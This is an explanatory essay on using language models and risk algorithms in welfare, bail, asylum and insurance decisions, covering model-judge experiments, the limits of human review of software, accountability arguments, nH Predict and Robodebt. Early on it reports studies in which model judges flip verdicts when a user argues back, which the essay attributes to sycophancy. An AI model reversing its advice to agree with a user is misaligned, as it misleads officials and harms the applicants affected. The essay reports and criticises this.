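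The next two tests are easier to interpret. In one, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should never change who wins. In the other, they asked a judge for a decision without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the side it had decided against. They presented this either as a new case or as a reply in a conversation that included the judge's first answer. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

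| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Changed its decision, new case | Changed its decision, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (longer thinking) | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (longer thinking) | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 82% | 77% |

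Chance could account for the Gemini figure in the first column. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer in 92% of runs, and two runs of a model that consistent can disagree up to about 15% of the time. Chance can't easily account for the Claude figure, since Claude gave its usual answer in 97% of runs. The headline measure can make a judge look more independent than it is. GPT-5 nano was among the judges least affected by the quality of the advocate, but in most trials its verdict depended on which side it read first.

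In the last two columns, the same argument changed Claude's decision five times as often when it came as a reply in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire when companies train them to be helpful. A welfare official who thinks an applicant deserves a home visit might argue with a model that advises against it. The model may well reverse its advice, and she could then record that it supported her view.

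The results for competing advocates suggest a problem for the applicant too. If she writes her own objection and the city's lawyers draft theirs with a strong model, a model that compares the two could favour the city in a close case for reasons unrelated to her finances. Larger models were much harder than small ones to sway with one-sided arguments, so this weakness may shrink. The researchers deliberately used difficult cases and did not test whether a good advocate could win a case that clearly deserved to lose.

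### Two rulings for a human to choose between

In all of these experiments, researchers ask a model to reach a decision. Gradoni, in *Rhetorical Machines for Human Rights-Based Adjudication*, thinks this is the wrong task for a model. He accepts that balancing rights is not easily reduced to calculation, and takes this as a reason to use language models. Since no proof is available, he argues, a judge has to persuade readers that the outcome is acceptable, and models are very good at writing persuasive prose.

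Gradoni also answers the complaint that nobody can see how a model reaches its conclusions, pointing out that judges deliberate in secret too. Albie Sachs, who sat on South Africa's Constitutional Court, wrote that every judgment he produced was "a lie" because its calm tone hid an agitated process. Gradoni concludes that critics should examine the text a model produces and worry less about the computation behind it.

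He would start with disputes over social media posts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to an independent settlement body at little or no cost, and the ruling doesn't bind either side. Platforms reported at least 3.6 billion moderation decisions in a recent six-month period. Any of them could in theory lead to a dispute, and no court could write careful human rights rulings on that scale.

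Gradoni's proposed system, Orthos, would draft two complete rulings on each complaint, one favoring the user and one favoring the platform, in the same tone and with equal care. A person would then choose one and edit it if necessary. Orthos could also privately record which ruling it rated higher. If its ratings matched people's choices over a long period, the settlement body might reduce human supervision.

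He tried the idea with ChatGPT in September 2025, using an invented case. An art student posts a video called "Rehearsal for My Funeral", in which she lies still on a bed of rose petals while a phone on her chest whispers, "Don't report me, I'm still here". TikTok removes it as a depiction of self-harm and suspends her account for a week. She replies that it was a performance about mourning online, and her art school confirms this.

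The ruling for the student argued that removing the video did not protect anyone. Even if it did, TikTok could have used a milder measure, and even if no milder measure would have worked, her freedom of expression outweighed a hypothetical risk. This reasoning is sound because a measure that fails any one part of the proportionality test fails the whole test. When ChatGPT wrote the ruling for TikTok, it kept the same "even if" structure, as though passing one part were enough to justify the removal. It made this error despite having earlier shown a refined understanding of the test in theory.

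Gradoni thinks this slip confirms the need for human oversight but only slightly reduces the model's value as a writer. That seems too generous. A user who loses her case on reasoning that reverses the test has not received a good explanation, however well it reads, and a busy reviewer might miss the error because the surrounding prose would be fluent.

The trial also shows that the idea is far from working at scale. It took about 12 hours, including several hours of prompting to get the first ruling right, although the second needed only about one hour. Gradoni presents the trial as an illustration and expects a purpose-built system to do better.

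When a model drafts the case for each side instead of giving a verdict, the reviewer sees the best case against her first instinct and isn't pushed toward a single conclusion. A welfare office could use this method by asking for one memo that defends a home visit and another that defends a letter. But if the memos are equally persuasive, they don't help the reviewer choose. If one is more persuasive, it may win because of its style, much as the stronger advocates did with the model judges.

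The plan to relax supervision has a similar weakness. People who read a model's drafts all day may come to think like the model, so growing agreement between them wouldn't show that either was right. Gradoni himself wants people to keep the final choice for now. He thinks it would be reckless to do without human experience when nobody yet knows what it contributes to a moral decision.

### What could the answers be checked against?

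Agreement with courts is useful evidence for a lawyer who wants to know whether a client will win, but weaker evidence about what is fair. In the Chinese experiment, the models that predicted real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased. If courts punish rural defendants more harshly, a model can improve its score by doing the same. In the free-speech study, the students marked GPT-5.4 down for missing the Court's point about prison staff, but someone who thought the Court had been too lenient with the prison would be less troubled by the omission. When appeal judges have split, as they did in all 15 cases that Suttle and Lillis used, a model that sides with the dissenters is not obviously wrong.

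The public is a better benchmark for some questions than for others. Negligence depends partly on what ordinary people regard as reasonable care, so their answers have some authority there. Their answers have less authority over how long the state may detain an immigrant, since rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority might treat badly. Averages also hide disagreement, so a model that gives the public's median answer every time may still match the views of few individuals.

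Another problem with asking people to rate a model's moral advice is that a polished answer can impress them and still be wrong. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) found that American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those written by people. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Both studies measured how the advice struck readers who did not have to live with its consequences.

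Expert opinion is also hard to use when two law graduates agree on little more than half of the arguments they compare. Models that grade other models agree more often, but that may only reflect what the graders have in common.

A city can still test a model without knowing the right answer. It could take 200 closed welfare files and ask the model whether each applicant warranted a home visit. Then it could ask again after changing the applicant's nationality, putting the city's arguments after the applicant's, or having an official object to the advice without giving a reason. None of these changes should affect the answer. If one does, the model has a fault that people can recognise even if they disagree about home visits. The city could also check whether the facts the model cites are in the file. GPT-5.4 did well on this in the free-speech cases, where every paragraph number it cited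 was real.

The city would have to repeat these checks whenever it changed models. GPT-5.4 is the newest model whose own judgments these studies tested, and companies have since released stronger ones. Nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on those models. The evidence on whether they would do better is mixed. Larger models were better at resisting one-sided arguments, but size made no clear difference to bias in sentencing.

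A model could pass the checks and still be a poor judge of proportionality. If it recommended a home visit for every applicant, it would pass all of the tests that change an irrelevant detail, because its answer would never change. To catch that, the city would need pairs of files where the answer should differ. For example, the applicant might have already handed over her bank statements, or be seriously ill, in one file but not the other. Before officials could mark the model's answers, they would have to agree that these facts should count against a visit, and how strongly.

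## Do people judge better, alone or when reviewing a machine?

Officials can mark a model's answers against their own judgement only if they agree with one another, and often they don't. If two officials can read the same file and reach opposite decisions, the result depends on which of them gets it. This is the strongest argument for automation, because a statistical model gives the same file the same score every time. Many organisations compromise by having software recommend and a person decide, which protects people only if the person deciding notices when the software is wrong.

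### When the result depends on who decides

American asylum cases show how far human decisions can vary. In 2007, one immigration judge in New York denied 91.6% of asylum claims while a colleague in the same court denied 9.5%, according to TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses government records. Judges still varied widely in the six years to September 2024, when denial rates in San Francisco ranged from 1.3% to 91.6%, according to TRAC figures reproduced in Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*.

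These ranges may exaggerate the role of the judge, because one judge might mostly hear detained people without lawyers while another hears people with better-prepared claims. In 2008, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adjusted for measured differences between cases and still found large gaps between judges. In 14 of the 19 courts it examined, people who had applied on their own initiative were at least four times more likely to win asylum before the most generous judge than before the least generous. The same was true in 13 of the 19 courts for people who sought asylum as a defence against deportation.

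Judges also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end of that period than at the start, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. By then the government had changed its immigration policies and replaced many other judges. In June 2026, judges across the country denied 94% of claims.

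When nearly everyone loses, the choice of judge matters less. But that consistency doesn't make the decisions fairer, and software could produce it too.

### The New York bail study

A good formula might be more accurate than people as well as more consistent. The best-known test of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied arrests made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age.

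Their simulations suggested that the city could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. The researchers also found that the city could make such gains while reducing racial disparities in jail.

Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome.

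The New York team partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 fail to appear. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can use the model to select ten of them to jail and count the actual failures among the other 80. If eight of the ten had failed to appear, ten failures would remain, compared with the strict judge's 14.

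The headline projections required more guesswork, because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar people whom judges had released. The judges may have seen something in the courtroom that the data left out. *Learning under selective labels* also points out that if judges always jail a certain type of defendant, there is no released group to compare them with. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every technique for filling in the missing outcomes still depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

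The study also assessed judges' decisions only by whether released defendants came back to court. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant looks after small children may have weighed the harm of jail correctly, but the comparison doesn't account for that harm.

### Is a biased program easier to catch than a biased person?

Even a program that is no more accurate than people may be easier to check for discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An auditor can test any program, not just a language model, by changing an applicant's nationality and running the case again. This doesn't work with a caseworker, who would soon recognise the files. Asking her may not reveal bias either, because she may sincerely believe that nationality never influences her. Once the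 auditor finds a fault in a program, the city can correct it for everyone at once, whereas retraining 100 caseworkers takes longer and may not work.

An auditor who can't run the software has little advantage over one who interviews caseworkers. Amsterdam let outsiders examine Smart Check closely, but in the SyRI case the Dutch state kept its risk model secret even from the court.

Automation also spreads mistakes further, for example when every officer consults the same language model. If a caseworker wrongly suspects an applicant, the applicant can apply again and may get a different caseworker who doesn't, but a program will give the same result each time. Mistakes in a program are easier to find, but they do more damage until someone finds them.

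### What judges do with a risk score

Human review is meant to limit that damage. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that rely on such review. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require that staff be free to depart from its recommendations, or that human involvement be meaningful.

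Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms have two flaws. They assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence mostly contradicts. They also make a bad algorithm easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they use the software.

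Field studies of American judges support his doubts, but because judges departed from the software's recommendations, not because they obeyed them. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released more defendants at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, which increased the disparity between the two groups.

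*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 2024 paper, describes a randomised experiment in Wisconsin that tested whether a score helped one judge. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a points system to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The judge saw the score in only some cases. He could release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail.

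Without the assessment, the judge demanded cash bail in 238 cases, and the assessment would have recommended it in 149 of them (63%). With the assessment, he demanded it in 243 cases, 173 of which (71%) matched the recommendation. The assessment therefore seems to have influenced him slightly, but his decisions did not become measurably more accurate. When his decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher, and the assessment alone generally performed worse than he did.

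The experiment shows that a score that looks useful on paper may add little when an experienced person uses it. It doesn't refute the New York study, because the Wisconsin assessment is a simpler tool and the experiment covered only one judge.

Overriding the software more often wouldn't necessarily improve the results either. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects six of those 20 but also overturns eight of the 80 good ones. Her 14 changes leave 22 wrong decisions, two more than if she had accepted every recommendation. An agency therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether its review works.

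### Do reviewers notice unfair recommendations?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent experiment on this question, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay money or keep it. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

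In the experiment, 460 professionals decided alone. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men. The remaining 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either model. Those who had the generic model knew it discriminated but didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025), and it did not reduce bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they departed from the fair model's advice in ways that suited those preferences.

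Automation bias explains only part of this, because the professionals deferred to a discriminatory model but also overrode a fair one to suit their own prejudices. If a city removed nationality from its software, its reviewers could still reintroduce the bias.

The experiment gave people some reason to accept discrimination. Gender and nationality helped the generic model predict performance in the researchers' tests, and the professionals' pay depended on performance. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Participants saw the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used, so they had no other evidence that might have exposed a mistake.

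An American experiment on screening job applications found a stronger effect. Kyra Wilson and colleagues gave 528 people recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that participants followed these recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The comparison is troubling because people who had shown no racial preference on their own acquired one from the software they were reviewing.

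Better information about a model may help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of how fair it was. The explanations made the joint decisions fairer. This result is more encouraging than the European one, where a warning that the model might discriminate did not stop people from following it. The difference might come from the explanations or from the task. An experiment of this kind also can't show whether people would still read the explanations after months of routine cases.

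Review works better when the reviewer can look up the answer. If a debtor never responds to a lawsuit, an American court can issue a default judgment ordering payment without a trial. Before it does, someone should check that the creditor's papers are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured how accurately people did this with and without AI. People working alone were right 78% of the time about the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued in time, and AI help raised this by about ten percentage points. They were already 97% accurate about whether the file contained a sworn declaration, and AI help added only a point or two.

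When the AI in the study was wrong, and independent judgment therefore mattered most, people who had seen its recommendation decided correctly slightly less often than people working alone. An average accuracy figure would not show this, because seeing the recommendation made people more accurate overall.

A careful reviewer can check a payment date against the welfare file. A bad recommendation for an unannounced visit is much harder to recognise, because nothing in the file shows whether the applicant deserves one.

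### The nH Predict case

Participants in these experiments had no manager pressing them to agree with the software. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described how staff at NaviHealth reportedly did. NaviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing care for private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a publicly funded programme mainly for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

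One of those patients was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded severe pain, and she couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

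On paper, NaviHealth had two layers of human review. A case manager gathered the medical records, ran the software and recommended more care or a refusal, and a physician made the final decision. But internal documents that STAT obtained show that in 2022, case managers had to keep patients' total stays within 3% of the days the software projected. In 2023, the company tightened the target to less than 1%.

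The company calculated the target across all of a case manager's patients. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for 101 days between them. If one patient caught pneumonia and needed four extra days, the case manager would miss the target unless the other nine left a total of three days early. A target like this can put pressure on the other patients' care when one has a complication.

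Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. Another case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves an hour per patient to collect documents, attend meetings and speak to the family.

The physicians' review also seems to have been flawed. In 2021, staff complained that a physician kept refusing care they had recommended, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In two of the cases staff raised, patients still needed intravenous antibiotics when the software projected that they could go home. Several former employees nevertheless thought the software was useful for understanding patients' needs, but objected to how managers made them use it.

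UnitedHealth said it was "false" that it uses a tool to deny care or rewards staff for doing so. It said medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients.

Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth, whose documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The court is allowing the plaintiffs to argue that the company broke this promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about its internal oversight of the software and about how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care. The company did not have to disclose the data, rules or source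 code behind nH Predict, because the judge did not think they were relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. The order does not decide whether the software made coverage decisions.

It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, since staff training and targets changed in the same years. In August 2026, the case was still awaiting expert reports and a decision on whether to allow a class action, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

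### When review can change the outcome

If STAT's account is right, adding a third reviewer at NaviHealth would have achieved little, because the people who knew the patients couldn't grant more care, and a physician who could grant it reportedly wasn't reading their notes. The judge in Frances Walter's case had the notes, the power to reverse the decision and no target to meet. A welfare office can try to give its own staff similar information, authority and freedom from targets before anyone has to go to court.

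Reviewers need enough time to disagree with the software. Green makes this point in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025, in Hindi), observing that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. If software flags 500 applications a month and the city assigns one employee with 150 working hours to check them, she has 18 minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that a bank statement is missing, but it is unlikely to be enough to find out why. Accepting the flag will usually be the quickest way to finish.

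They also need information that the software didn't have. An employee who sees only a risk score and the facts behind it is in the same position as the European professionals. She can judge whether the score seems plausible, but she can't tell from the file that the second address belongs to a relative who is looking after the applicant's children. She could find that out by phoning the applicant.

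The person who makes the call should be able to cancel the visit herself. If she has to persuade a manager who has seen only the score, the city has given the decision to someone who knows less about the case, much as NaviHealth reportedly did. But the Kentucky studies suggest that giving reviewers more freedom is risky without checking how they use it. The city could ask staff for a short reason whenever they follow or reject a flag, and compare their decisions across groups of applicants.

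The right to overrule software does little good if using it is risky. Employees can feel pressure to agree even without a target like NaviHealth's. If an employee rejects a flag and the applicant turns out to be committing fraud, the file shows that she wrongly overruled the software. If she accepts a bad flag, she can say that she followed the system, and the applicant bears most of the harm. A manager who reviews only rejected flags adds to the pressure. He could instead review equal numbers of accepted and rejected flags, and count an unnecessary visit as a mistake too.

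Reviewers may also judge better if they decide before seeing the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar techniques in *To Trust or to Think*, where people used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these techniques, but liked them less than simpler designs. Choosing ingredients is very different from deciding someone's benefits, so a city would have to test the method on its own staff. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes software for bail decisions that offers advice only when it is likely to improve the person's judgement.

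For a welfare check, before the score appears, an employee could read the application and record whether she would investigate. The applications she reads should include some that the software didn't flag. If she reads only flagged applications, she will never find the cases it missed, and she may forget what an ordinary application looks like. Her first judgements would also let the city count how often the score changed her mind, and in which direction.

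This kind of review is expensive. Amsterdam wanted software to take over the caseworkers' first screening, but an employee who reads each file properly, phones the applicant and forms her own view repeats that screening. The city could save money by reviewing only a sample, or only the flags that lead to a home visit. It would then have to decide which applicants can go without a careful human check, and what happens to those the software misjudges.

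## Why might an accurate system still lack the authority to decide?

Authority is the right to make decisions that others must accept even when they disagree. It usually comes from a law, an election, an appointment or the consent of the people involved. A retired judge might reach the correct verdict in every trial she reads about, but she can't send anyone to prison. Similarly, if Amsterdam had a program that decided as well as the best caseworkers, even in hard cases, the city would save much of the cost of human review but would still have to explain what entitles the program to stop somebody's payment.

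A legislature could give a program that right. Critics have offered several reasons why it shouldn't, even if the program is accurate.

### Reasons and replies

When the city refuses an applicant, she can ask why and respond. She might explain that the €4,000 in her account had been collected for her mother's funeral, or accept the facts and argue that the rule should make an exception for her. An official who gives a reason commits himself to it. If the €4,000 was his only ground for refusing her and her explanation is true, he has to change the decision or find another ground he is willing to defend.

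AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. An official called a referee would sign or revise the ruling, and the department would investigate each disagreement with the software. If a claimant asked what a sentence in the ruling meant, the referee, who hadn't written it, might have to work it out.

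A program that matched the best judges would respond to good arguments and resist bad ones, unlike the language models that change their answers just because a user argues with them. But it still couldn't owe the applicant a reply. An official who ignores her explanation has wronged her, and a court can hold him to his duty, whereas a program that ignores it has malfunctioned. The argument from reasons depends on this difference, though someone who cares only about getting the right result may think it is minor.

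### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that keep learning while in use weaken this control, since neither the maker nor the operator can predict their behaviour. If such a machine causes harm, it seems unfair to blame the maker or operator and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias thought society would have to give up these machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible, a problem he named the "responsibility gap".

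In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose one kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander didn't choose to target those soldiers. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths.

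The gap is narrower for a welfare program. A manager who introduces one knows it will make mistakes, even if she can't predict which, and she is at fault if she doesn't test it or ignores complaints. If she did everything she reasonably could, there may be nobody to blame for a surprising error. The same is true when a careful surgeon's operation goes wrong, though the hospital can still compensate the patient.

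Responsibility can also be spread too thinly. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets one system coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation and policing, and set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols concentrate where more incidents have been recorded, and then record still more. The system is working as designed, but no official can fully explain how it traded one goal against another, which Santoro calls an attribution problem.

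### Who chooses between values?

Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data selection, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much efficiency to give up for equality. Residents complain to elected officials after they see the results, but the designers set the priorities much earlier. He therefore wants governments to set limits before a system is in use, including limits on what it may optimise and when it may act alone.

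Even an excellent program might lack the authority to decide. It might find a sensible balance between catching fraud and leaving people alone, but residents disagree about where the balance should lie. They can vote out a council whose choice they dislike.

The argument also allows a lot of automation. If a council votes to refuse benefits to anyone with savings above €10,000, software can apply that limit without choosing between values. An applicant with €10,100 who thinks the limit is too low can complain to the councillors who voted for it. Managers can likewise answer for detailed instructions they have written.

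In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) takes this idea much further. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model, Judge.AI, applies them. The model could also advise people how the law applies to something they plan to do. Kieffaber thinks textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, should welcome it.

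His division of labour works less well when a law leaves the difficult choice open. If the council votes only that investigations must be "proportionate", whoever applies that word has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much money. The councillors can be held accountable for handing that decision to a program, but they haven't made it.

### Judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people shouldn't give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct legal decision, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human should accept, because human concerns are foreign to it.

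In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation that computers do extremely well. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the calculation is about, and responsibility for acting on it. A caseworker who reads "no fixed address" can understand that a person needs somewhere to sleep tonight, and care whether the file is right. A program could process the phrase correctly without caring about the person or the file's accuracy.

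Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are responding to people who defend algorithms by pointing to the flaws of human decision-makers.

If these arguments are predictions that software will decide badly, they don't count against a program that matches the best judges. They could still be right as claims about how people ought to treat one another. Those claims are more persuasive for a finding of fraud, which condemns someone, than for a request for a missing bank statement.

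### Volokh's test for an AI judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produces them. He suggests a contest in which the program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. Volokh would in principle accept the program as a judge if it did at least as well as the average judge at persuading the panel that its decisions were correct, not just well argued.

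Volokh replies to critics like Weizenbaum that litigants want wise and compassionate judgments, which a program might produce without being wise or compassionate itself. If compassion matters, the panel can look for it in the opinions. Volokh admits that the opinions might not describe how the program reached its decisions, because the program would choose whichever result it could defend most persuasively. But he points out that human judges often can't say with confidence why they reached a decision either.

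The test depends heavily on the panel's ability to recognise a good decision. In the free-speech study described earlier, GPT-5.4's better-rated assessments were no more likely to match the court's conclusion. Many welfare disputes are about facts, and a legal panel can't tell whether the money in an applicant's account was for a funeral. Volokh would test fact-finding separately.

He doesn't claim that passing the test would give a program authority. He thinks most American courts would need a constitutional change before they could use AI judges, and that the change should have broad support. Before then, businesses could agree to let a program arbitrate their disputes. A welfare applicant doesn't consent in the same way, because she gets no money if she refuses the city's procedure.

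### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

European data protection law limits some decisions that software makes alone. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that no principle justifies a general right to have a human decide.

He argues that machines often predict more accurately than people, and that a human decision isn't always more dignified. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her life, and might prefer a program that doesn't judge her. She may hope that a human will show mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

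Catherine Taylor's case is harder for Huq to answer. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused housing assistance in Arkansas until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that one such case doesn't show that human review improves decisions overall. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

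Huq also doubts that letting only the losers appeal would help, because reviewers could still add more errors than they correct. Suppose they overturn eight wrong refusals and nine correct ones. By Huq's reasoning, the extra error counts against the appeals. But the appeals also gave eight people money they were entitled to, along with nine who weren't. A council could reasonably prefer this result if it thinks wrongly refusing a benefit is much worse than wrongly paying one.

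Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, he means a decision by a system that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the industry's usual standards. He isn't using "calibrated" in the statistical sense. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

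Huq's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. He wrote this before language models could argue fluently about ethics. Presumably he would still let a program predict which applications contain errors and leave people to decide whether a home visit is proportionate.

A right may not need the kind of foundation Huq was looking for. Shany (2023) examines how people have justified new human rights, and includes broad political support among the criteria. If most voters want a human to decide whether they get a benefit, a legislature can give them that right, though it should tell them that human decisions may be slower and less accurate.

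### If the city is liable and everyone can appeal

Suppose the city pays for harm caused by its program's mistakes, and any applicant can appeal to a person with the power to reverse the decision. This closes most of the responsibility gap, because applicants can get compensation even if nobody was at fault. But taxpayers fund the payments, and the manager who introduced a bad program may lose nothing. The same can happen when human caseworkers make the mistakes.

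The argument from reasons is also weaker if the appeal works. For that, the city has to tell the applicant the real grounds for its decision, since she can't usefully reply to a persuasive opinion that leaves them out. It also has to hear her quickly, because a family that wins after six months without a payment may already have lost its home.

Liability and appeals don't give a program public authorisation to decide. Suppose a council's program decided how many mistaken home visits were acceptable for each fraud caught. An appeal might cancel one visit without changing that policy. The council would need to make that choice itself, and a program could then apply it without a person deciding every case.

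The argument from judgment still holds too, at least for people who think it is wrong in itself for a machine to condemn someone. A council could respect that view by letting only humans make findings of fraud.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was far from matching the best human judges, but it shows what can happen to liability and appeals in practice. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains how it worked. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services divided their yearly income from tax records by 26. If the result didn't match what a person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

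A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she was earning nothing. Her income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

The law required the department to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight, but Robodebt used averaged income. According to *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), the scheme also unlawfully shifted the burden of proof onto recipients and raised debts without adequate evidence. Government departments already held data showing that recipients' incomes were less stable than averaging assumed.

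Carney takes his main figures from the official inquiry. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. The total reached A$2.4 billion after another settlement in 2025. An earlier report, *Accountability and justice*, put the number of people affected at about 433,000 and estimated that the government had pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

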